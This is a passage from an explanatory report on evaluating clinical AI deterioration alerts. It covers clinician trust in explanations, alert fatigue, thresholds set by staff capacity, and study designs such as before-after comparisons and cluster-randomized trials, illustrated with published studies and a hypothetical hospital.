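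Clinicians with similar training can react differently to the same explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with an explanation as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, although with ten participants they could have found only very strong predictors.

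### Why trust can rise without better decisions

Two reviews from 2026 cover many such experiments. The first, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* by Jackson, Brown and colleagues, includes 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ten studies measured trust or related attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong.

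Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, in *Nature Communications*, reports one of the better individual results, a gain of 2.8 percentage points in dermatologists' accuracy with explanations, compared with the same kind of AI without them.

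These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate trust in a model from the ability to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Trust is a general attitude, so people who trust a model more tend to accept more of its advice, including its mistakes. Whether that improves decisions depends largely on how often the model is right. With the effects in the table from Khanna and colleagues, explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI is right more than 44% of the time (4.9/(6.3 + 4.9)). Studies of the same kind of explanation can therefore find that it helps when the model is accurate and harms when the model is poor.

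At the invented hospital, only 24% of alerts are correct. If explanations had the same effects there, they would lower the accuracy of decisions about alerts by 2.2 points (0.24 × 6.3 − 0.76 × 4.9 = −2.2). This is only an illustration, because choosing among five diagnoses is a different task from responding to an alert. But it gives the committee reason to be wary of results from experiments in which the AI was right 70% or 80% of the time.

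Lower trust can be a good sign. In some of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, trust fell when the software explained incorrect advice, as it should. The reviewers recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when it deserves to be accepted. Nicolson and colleagues measured something similar from behavior, counting reliance as appropriate when a clinician relied on a model estimate that was better than the clinician's own, or didn't rely on one that was worse. Decisions were appropriate 66% of the time with the estimate alone and 69% with explanations, again not a significant difference. Participants became more confident, but their trust in the model did not rise.

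A vendor might do better to show how the model performed on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 272 participants information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when shown its record on past cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but not when told its overall accuracy. They did not report understanding the system any better, so questionnaires about understanding would not have detected the benefit.

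### An acceptance test for the invented hospital

The hospital can run its own experiment before deciding whether to show explanations with its alerts. The cases should come from its past records, with the model's real scores and the vendor software's explanations of those scores. Staff see each record as it stood when the model scored it, and the committee knows what happened next.

The set should include patients with true alerts, patients with false alerts, and some who deteriorated without an alert, because a low score can wrongly reassure staff. For some of the false alerts, the explanation should expose the mistake, for example by listing a mistyped temperature. For others, it should cite accurate facts that make the alert look convincing. Staff must also be able to judge the patients correctly often without help, or the test will have the same weakness as the experiment with primary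 care doctors.

Each nurse or doctor decides whether to call for an urgent review under three conditions: without the model, with the score alone, and with the score and its explanation. Nobody should see the same patient twice, and each patient should appear under all three conditions, with different staff in each. Without the score-alone condition, the committee might credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the score.

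The committee then counts two errors separately. A wrong rejection means that staff do not call for a review of a patient who goes on to deteriorate. A wrong acceptance means that they call for one on a patient who does not need it. Suppose the test gives the following error rates, applied here to the hospital's 300 true and 950 false alerts a year:

| Condition | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Combined harm, in missed patients |
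|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40%, or 120 | 20%, or 190 | 120 + 190/9 = 141 |
| Score alone | 25%, or 75 | 30%, or 285 | 75 + 285/9 = 107 |
| Score with explanation | 20%, or 60 | 50%, or 475 | 60 + 475/9 = 113 |

The last column uses the hospital's own 10% threshold, which treats nine needless reviews as equal in harm to one missed patient. The score is clearly useful. Adding the explanation finds 15 more deteriorating patients but causes 190 more needless reviews, which do as much harm as missing 21 patients, so the hospital would do better to show the score alone. A survey of trust could easily lead to the opposite conclusion, because staff acted on 57% of alerts with the explanation and only 41% without it. The committee should set the ratio before the test, because the same results would favor the explanation if it accepted 19 needless reviews for each patient found.

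Reviews of patients who had no alert need to be counted separately. If staff request fewer reviews of these patients when they see the low score than when they see no score, the low score is reassuring staff about patients the model has missed.

Small tests can easily miss a harmful explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of false alerts that clinicians accept, the hospital needs about 350 decisions on false alerts in each condition. If every participant judges ten false alerts per condition, that requires 35 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike. Adding six true alerts and four missed patients per condition would bring each participant's total to 60 patients, fewer than the 80 X-rays that Kayser and colleagues used.

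The test should also vary when staff see the model's output. Half could record their own decision before seeing it and then revise, while the others see it from the start. Xu and colleagues recommend having doctors decide first. In their experiments, showing the AI's answer first did not change final accuracy, but it raised the share of deferential participants by 19 points among doctors who saw language-model explanations. That figure depends on the same doubtful definition of deference.

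Having clinicians commit to a decision before they see the advice is not enough protection. All the students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues did this, and many still abandoned a correct diagnosis. Committing first may also make the advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. A hospital that tests both orders can find out which problem is larger among its own staff. If it records each clinician's decision before and after the advice, it can also see who changed a right decision to a wrong one.

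### What written cases leave out

Nearly all the evidence on explanations comes from surveys and simulations. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only two took place in real clinical settings. Thirty-six concerned diagnosis, most often from images or video, and three concerned triage or risk assessment, which is closer to what a ward alert does.

The experimental setting could bias the results in either direction. A nurse on a ward can count the patient's breaths and ask a colleague, which should make a wrong alert easier to reject than it is on paper. But the nurse may also have several other patients and no time to think about the explanation. Participants in an experiment have to look at every case, and some are paid more for correct answers. In the X-ray study, average decision time rose from 36 seconds without an explanation to 43 seconds with one in text. Clinicians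 who are short of time may not read the text.

The proportion of wrong advice in an experiment also seldom matches that on a ward, because the experimenter includes enough right and wrong advice to measure responses to both. Staff who learn over several months that three in four alerts are false may start to discount all of them, however good the explanations are. They may also learn which explanations tend to accompany false alerts and become better at rejecting those alerts. A single-session experiment can't detect either change.

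Finally, a wrong answer on paper does not harm a patient, and a participant who ticks "urgent review" does not have to call a busy doctor at three in the morning.

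## Fitting the model into clinical work

On a ward, an alert has to reach someone with the authority and time to act on it. The hospital has to decide who gets the alert, when and how it arrives, what the recipient should do next and how many alerts one person can handle in a day.

### From a score to the bedside

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina first built the National Early Warning Score into its record system. According to DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, the warnings did not effectively reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care, and they gave frontline nurses alarm fatigue, a loss of attention caused by too many warnings. In May 2025 the hospital launched a machine-learning model for units whose patients need closer monitoring than those on an ordinary ward. Its alerts go to the charge nurse of a dedicated response team.

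The software rescores each patient every 20 minutes. When the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours passes a threshold, the software pages the nurse's phone with the patient's record number, bed and risk category, and the time of the calculation. The message does not include the reasons for the alert, although Duke is evaluating whether to add flags for particular clinical problems.

Nurses at Duke's Raleigh hospital follow a clear procedure when they get a page. The nurse reads the chart and then briefly examines the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and talks to the attending physician. If the nurse is only concerned, they tell the doctor on first call and the bedside nurse. In both cases, the nurse adds the patient to a list of patients to check on over the next 24 hours and writes a note, which the hospital can later use to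 see whether anyone acted on the page.

A dedicated team also gets more practice. If 200 ward nurses at the hypothetical hospital shared the 1,250 flagged patients equally, each would see about six a year and might have to look up the procedure every time. But a response nurse doesn't know the patient, so a quick call to the bedside nurse is a sensible first step. The bedside nurse may know, for example, that a fast pulse followed a walk to the bathroom.

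The best time for a prediction depends on when someone makes the decision it is meant to inform. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, one model runs each morning before ward rounds and another at a set time before surgery, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, but fires too early if the doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

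Choosing where to show a risk score requires knowing where staff look for information. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, interviewed 15 clinicians at an American trauma center and spent about 100 hours watching them and their teams work. The clinicians estimated they spent three to four hours of each 12-hour shift in the record. Billing rules and copied text had made the notes so long that one nurse practitioner assumed nobody would read theirs in full, and cared more about presenting the patient well on rounds. At that center, a risk score in a note would probably go unread, while one on the list the team discusses at handover would have a better chance of being seen.

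Copied text is also a problem for any model that reads notes. Lee and colleagues saw a resident who had copied the previous day's text discover that the note still listed a feeding tube that staff had already removed.

### The alert burden at the invented hospital

The hypothetical hospital's model flags 1,250 patients a year, or 3.4 a day, with about three false alerts for each true one. If each review takes 30 minutes, including walking to the patient and writing the note, staff will spend 1.7 hours a day on alerts.

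That calculation assumes one alert per patient, but a patient whose risk stays high can trigger many. By mid-April 2026, Duke's main hospital had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or about 2.8 per stay. At the same rate, the invented hospital's figures would change as follows:

| | One alert per patient | 2.8 alerts per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a year | 1,250 | 3,500 |
| Alerts a day | 3.4 | 9.6 |
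| Alerts for each deteriorating patient flagged | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Hours of review a day | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The model finds the same 300 deteriorating patients in both columns, so the extra three hours a day would go mostly to patients staff had already seen.

Duke limits repeats by "snoozing" a patient's alerts for six hours after each page, so a patient who stays above the threshold all day can trigger at most four pages instead of 72. The response nurses helped lengthen the snooze from four hours and exclude patients receiving only comfort care. These changes may explain why DIHI reports 8.7 notifications a day when its totals since launch average about 12.

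A snooze is also risky, because if a patient gets worse an hour after a review, the software would send no alert for another five hours. The invented hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the snooze, and nurses should remain free to call for help without an alert.

Averages also don't show how many flagged patients arrive on busy days. If flagged patients arrived independently of one another, the hypothetical hospital would have six or more on about 48 days a year, even counting each patient only once. In a bad flu season, their arrivals would not be independent, and several might come on the same night.

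### Letting capacity set the threshold

The hospital chose its 10% threshold on the assumption that someone would review every flagged patient. Suppose instead that the invented hospital's response nurse can manage two reviews a day, or 730 a year, and takes patients in the order the alerts arrive. Suppose also that a threshold of 18% would flag exactly 730 patients, 213 of them correctly. Leaving aside repeats and busy days, the results would be:

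| Threshold | Patients flagged | Patients reviewed | Deteriorating patients reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,800 | 730 | 104 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 730 | 175 |
| 18% | 730 | 730 | 213 |
| 20% | 400 | 400 | 150 |

At a threshold of 10%, 520 flagged patients are never reviewed, and 125 of them deteriorate. Raising the threshold to 18% lets the nurse review 38 more of the patients who deteriorate, for the same amount of work. A threshold of 5% has the highest calculated sensitivity, but the nurse reaches the fewest deteriorating patients with it.

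Alerts arrive one at a time, and a nurse already at one bedside can't know that a sicker patient will appear in ten minutes. If the nurse could always take the highest scores first, a low threshold would do much less harm, because the patients the nurse didn't reach would be those at lowest risk.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyze the general case, in which staff ignore some alerts and also respond to some patients who had no alert. In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting a service, which rises to 60% if software flags them. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. With room for 40 requests, the hospital should flag 60 people to avoid wasting places. With room for only 10, it should flag about 30, because further flags would bring in lower-risk people who take places from those at higher risk.

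In this example, flagging too few people loses more of the achievable benefit than flagging too many. If the team has room for 40 people, flagging 40 instead of 60 loses about a fifth of the benefit. If it has room for 10, flagging 40 instead of 30 loses only about 1%, so a threshold that is slightly too low may not matter much for a small team.

Chan and colleagues simulated a sepsis alert using data from eight New York hospitals and counted how many patients who needed the service received it. With commonly used thresholds, up to 40% fewer of these patients received it than with the best threshold. In some settings, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUROC of 0.826 by as much as 22.8%. The AUROC also counts thresholds at which the hospital could never have enough staff to respond. The 40% and 22.8% figures are the largest differences in a simulation, so a hospital shouldn't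 expect gains of that size.

The Toronto hospital lets clinical teams choose an alert threshold from a table. In the published example, a hypothetical model runs for ten months on 930 patients. One threshold produces 494 alerts, of which 31% are correct, and catches 75% of cases. Another produces 72 alerts, of which 54% are correct, but catches only 19% of cases. If each alert from a mortality model led to a visit by a scarce palliative care specialist, the team might choose the threshold with 72 alerts. If the patient's own doctors screened the alerts first, the team could choose the one with 494, although this would give those doctors more work.

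A hospital can also show the score to everyone and send alerts only for the patients at highest risk. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) suggests this for a model with about three false alerts for each true one, a ratio much like the invented hospital's. At that threshold the model caught only 27% of events, so staff would still need to check the scores of patients without alerts.

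### The RWJBarnabas study

The best-known recent example of a redesigned response comes from RWJBarnabas Health, the New Jersey hospital group. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that any hospital with Epic's record system can turn on. According to Pennic, the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 variables.

RWJBarnabas formed a committee in February 2023 to check Epic's predictive tool at its main hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the committee adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, set a "red" level at a score of 60, and chose to notify the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse. The hospitals then sent each red alert straight to the team's mobile phones.

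Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the evaluation in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and compared outcomes before and after the alerts began. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives the main results:

| Outcome among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

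Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Before adjustment for patients' risk, the death rate among high-risk patients fell by 4.5 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 22 patients. The headline figure of 18% is the reduction in the *odds* of death after adjustment. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so the later patients seem to have been at somewhat lower risk to begin with. An 18% reduction in the original odds would lower the death rate by about 3.3 points, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

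That would still be a very large benefit, and it is hard to explain by the extra team visits alone. The team saw about 12 more patients in every 100. If those visits accounted for the whole adjusted fall in deaths, more than one in four would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit could have come from the team seeing patients earlier than it otherwise would have. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.

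Because nobody assigned patients or hospitals at random, something else that changed over the same period could also have lowered deaths. The hospital group was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system, a move due to finish in October 2024. If the "before" period at some hospitals fell soon after the switch, care during it may have been worse than usual while staff learned the system. Risk adjustment can't correct for this, or for anything else the records don't measure.

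Another problem is that using the model can change which patients count as high-risk. When staff take vital signs more often, the score has more chances to reach 60, which can add milder cases to the group and make survival look better. The same could be true of the fall in sepsis deaths that Epic cited for its first model. Earlier treatment could have the opposite effect by keeping some patients below 60 and leaving a sicker group above it. Comparing deaths among all inpatients, whatever their score, would avoid the problem.

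*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier study of the same score, used a stronger comparison. It covered 9,938 patients in one academic hospital, where an alert triggered a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. It compared patients on either side of the alert threshold, since those just above and just below it should be otherwise alike. The alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

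In that study a rapid response call counted as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the plan. The invented hospital's committee should therefore decide before launch whether it expects its alert to produce more calls or fewer, because otherwise it could count either result as a success.

### Why staff override alerts

Alert burden is the number of alerts staff must handle and the work each one creates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, describes an academic medical center whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. The invented hospital's 3,500 alerts come to only about one for every three admissions, but they would add to many others, and staff who have learned to dismiss those may dismiss these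 too.

The same review cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the few warnings that matter. In a British study, nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cautions that the study covered a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Busier wards may also produce both more alerts and more overrides.

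Doctors who override an alert may still have paid attention to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a prompt about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60%. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, though the data don't show how often they did. All three are reasonable steps before changing a prescription.

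Doctors may also have information that the software doesn't use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with a previous prescription and 4% for everyone else, as calculated from the published counts. A doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has some reason to keep prescribing it. This may partly explain why family and internal medicine doctors, who often know their patients for years, overrode 52% of the warnings and emergency doctors 4%.

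Since 76% of the hypothetical hospital's alerts are false, a nurse with perfect judgment would dismiss 76% of them after looking at the patient. An override rate near zero would be more worrying, because it would suggest automation bias. The hospital should separately count how often staff dismissed an alert about a patient who later deteriorated.

### Other barriers to use

There is little evidence on what else helps or blocks these systems in practice. For *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Bogner, Thomas and colleagues screened 10,875 articles and found 13 that described systems in real use. Only nine of those reported what had helped or hindered the systems.

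Those nine studies mentioned 16 barriers and 12 helpful factors. The barriers included outputs that clinicians found hard to interpret, poor data, a bad fit with existing work, and users who lacked the skills or motivation. Six of the helpful factors concerned how the hospital ran the project, such as asking users early what they needed and involving them throughout. No study listed project management as a barrier, perhaps because the people who ran a project often wrote the article about it, and because failed projects seldom get an article.

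The review can't show which barrier matters most. Its search ended in May 2022, some of the systems used hand-written rules instead of machine learning, and most of the studies came from the United States. Bogner and colleagues note that none of the studies mentioned cost. The review's most useful advice for the invented hospital is to find out what users need before launch and to recruit a clinical champion, a respected colleague who will argue for the tool. The Toronto hospital won't start a project without one.

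### Testing the workflow before launch

The hospital should first map how staff now respond when patients deteriorate. Observers can follow the response nurse on day and night shifts and record who first noticed each sick patient, whom they called and how long each step took. Lee and colleagues sent a surgical clinician and a sociologist to watch the same events, and their notes differed considerably. The clinician recorded how data was used in each decision, while the sociologist recorded the pace of work and who did what. A hospital could similarly pair a nurse with someone from outside the ward. The map also shows how many reviews the response nurse already does, and therefore how many more they could take on.

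Staff can then rehearse with invented alerts sent to real phones, using a mannequin or an actor as the patient. The rehearsal should include awkward cases, such as two alerts at once, or an alert that arrives while the nurse is helping with a cardiac arrest. It can reveal that the ward is missing from a message, or that nobody knows who covers the phone during a break. Staff won't experience the fatigue that follows months of false alarms, so a rehearsal can't show its effects.

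The next step is a small supervised pilot on real patients. The usual rules for calling emergency help stay in force, and a senior clinician who isn't assigned to respond to the alerts checks every day for unanswered pages and missed patients. If the pilot wards take a fifth of the hypothetical hospital's admissions, the model will flag about 62 patients in three months, 15 of whom will deteriorate. That is far too few to measure an effect on deaths, but the hospital can estimate how often staff reach flagged patients within half an hour. If they reach 80% in that time, the estimate will be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate.

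The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers this stage, when clinicians first use a system on real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped to develop it, and that it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. One item covers the current standard practice, the intended users and how the system will fit into the care pathway, all of which the hospital can describe from its map. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that full trials have separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the report. DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so the committee again has to set its own.

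During the pilot, the hospital should count at least these things:

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Share of alerts dismissed, with the reason, separately for patients who did and didn't deteriorate | Staff may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest |
| Time to action | Minutes from the alert to a nurse at the bedside, and then to any treatment | Fast treatment of a false alert is a harm |
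| Workarounds | Observed departures from the procedure, such as silenced phones or pages passed to someone else | The software's own log will miss most of them |

Time to treatment is easy to misread. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by a British sepsis alert were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. That is good for patients with sepsis, but a hospital could reach the same figure by giving antibiotics to everyone the software flagged. The hospital should therefore also count how many treated patients did not need antibiotics.

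Only someone on the ward is likely to notice a workaround, and asking about it without blame is the best way to find out why it exists. For instance, a nurse might delay entering vital signs until the patient has settled, to avoid a page they expect to be false. The model would then have old data, and its alerts would come later for patients who really were getting worse. Reminding nurses to enter readings promptly would probably not solve this for long if the pages stayed as frequent, but a longer snooze or a higher alert threshold might.

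## Proving an effect on care and patients

A pilot can show that nurses reach flagged patients within half an hour. To learn whether those patients do better, a hospital needs an impact study, which compares care or outcomes with and without the model. Even if the model is accurate and staff follow it, patients may not benefit, for instance because doctors were already giving the right treatment or because the treatment doesn't work. An accurate model can even harm patients, and the usual measures of accuracy may not reveal the harm.

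### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center decides to treat only those with slow-growing tumors, who should live long enough to make the side effects worthwhile. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

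Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumor, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises. The model ranks patients better than before because its use has widened the gap between the two groups.

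A calibration plot would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But the usual remedy for poor calibration is to refit the model to recent patients. The refitted model would correctly predict 20%, and the center would keep denying those patients a treatment that works.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the center previously treated everyone the same way. If such a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it can't have affected outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUROC under fairly ordinary treatment effects, sometimes gaining more than 0.1. Doctors do use predictions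 to decide whom to treat. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

A ward alert normally directs more care to high-risk patients, and if that care works, the model can look less accurate. Suppose the invented hospital's response team prevents deterioration in 100 of the 300 patients whom the model correctly flags. The model would still issue 1,250 alerts, but only 200 of the flagged patients would deteriorate. Sensitivity would fall from 60% to 50%, and the share of correct alerts from 24% to 16%. A committee that looked only at these figures might switch off a model that was helping 100 patients a year. A broken data feed could produce the same figures, so the committee would need to know what had happened to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen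 clinicians access to the model.

### Comparing patients before and after launch

The cheapest impact study compares patients treated before the model's launch with patients treated after it, as the RWJBarnabas study did. The comparison can be convincing if outcomes change suddenly and by a large amount, and nothing else relevant changed at the time. But hospital survival often improves for other reasons, and a before-and-after study counts the whole improvement as the model's effect.

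*Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients at four groups of English hospitals between 2010 and 2020. After three of the groups introduced sepsis screening tools, their patients' odds of death were 5% to 12% lower. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had started earlier, the reduction was statistically significant in two of the three.

A control group makes the design stronger. If the death rate falls by 1 percentage point on wards with the alert and by 0.7 points on similar wards without it, the alert can account for at most 0.3 points of the fall. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues of CHARTwatch, a system that warns of patient deterioration. Deaths fell after its launch, but when the researchers subtracted the change in a control group,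 the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the system had no effect.

Some studies instead compare patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts did not. This is a poor comparison because staff don't respond at random. They may respond faster when an infection is obvious or a shift is well staffed, and either could affect survival. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses a study of a sepsis warning system in which deaths were 18.7% lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias.

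A January 2026 study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. Its software flagged 2,906 ward patients. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours (about 15 arrests) and in 2.07% of the rest (about 31). A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being reassessed or treated first, and so would probably be counted in the second group. The difference would disappear if eight of the 31 arrests happened before staff could respond and those patients would otherwise have been reassessed.

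### Randomizing patients

With enough patients, random allocation deals with these problems because the groups differ only by chance in everything except the use of the model. The simplest design randomizes individual patients, so staff see the model's output for some patients but not others.

The largest recent example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

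The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the standard method, which the researchers had defined in advance as a rate no more than 20% higher. The result narrowly met that criterion, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%.

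In a trial of breast cancer screening, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without AI, with the same specificity. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. For a tool that saves this much work, showing that patients do about as well is a reasonable aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is stronger than the evidence allows. The trial didn't test whether fewer women die of breast cancer, and AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

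Randomizing patients is harder on a ward. A doctor who sees predictions for half of their patients may get better at judging risk in the other half, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it is. The benefit could also look larger than it is. If the response nurse spends half an hour with a patient who has an alert, a control patient may have to wait, and the model would then appear to help partly because it had made the control group's care worse.

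### Randomizing doctors or wards

A cluster-randomized trial avoids most of this mixing by randomizing whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor, ward or hospital. Randomizing by hospital limits mixing the most, because staff on neighboring wards talk to each other and patients move between them. But a trial needs many clusters, and recruiting 40 hospitals is much harder than recruiting 40 wards.

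*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two impact studies of the model for nausea after surgery from the section on missing data, both at the same Dutch hospital. In the first, the researchers randomized 79 anesthesiologists, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. Half of the doctors saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation, with no advice about what to do. They gave significantly more preventive drugs than the control group, but their patients had no less nausea.

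The researchers couldn't tell which step had failed. The predictions may have been too weak (the AUROC was 0.68), the doctors may have given too few extra drugs, or the drugs may have worked less well than earlier trials suggested. Doctors in the control group were also already giving more drugs to higher-risk patients. In interviews and a survey, doctors said that turning a probability into a prescription took a lot of mental effort, especially for a decision they usually made by intuition.

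For the second study, the researchers added a recommendation based largely on international guidelines, and compared patients before and after the change. This time prescribing improved and nausea became less common. Both changes depended on the patient's predicted risk, as expected if the tool caused them. But the study was not randomized, and 34 of its 42 senior doctors had taken part in the first study and seen its results, which might have led them to prescribe more even without the recommendation. Based on the two studies, advice probably works better than a percentage alone, but only a trial that randomized doctors to one format or the other could establish this.

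Random allocation of a few dozen clusters can also leave the groups unequal. In the first nausea study, for example, 38% of patients in the group with predictions went home the same day, compared with 27% in the control group. The researchers now suggest also observing every doctor before the trial starts, so that each doctor's results during the trial can be compared with their earlier results.

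In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a ward alert at four American hospitals. CONCERN estimates risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, because worried nurses tend to check patients more often and write more about them. It shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list and doesn't interrupt anyone. The researchers randomized 74 wards and intensive care units, and staff in half of them could see the icon.

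Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The researchers also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, although their ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff noticed sick patients sooner.

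That is a very large effect for a colored icon, and two features of the analysis could have exaggerated it. The survival analysis counted only the first serious event of each stay, so a patient who was transferred unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Because the CONCERN units had more transfers, more of their deaths could have gone uncounted. The researchers also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of these events. If a red icon led to a conversation that ended in such an order, the analysis would have excluded a patient in the CONCERN group who was likely to die. Comparing all deaths among everyone admitted would show how much these choices affected the result.

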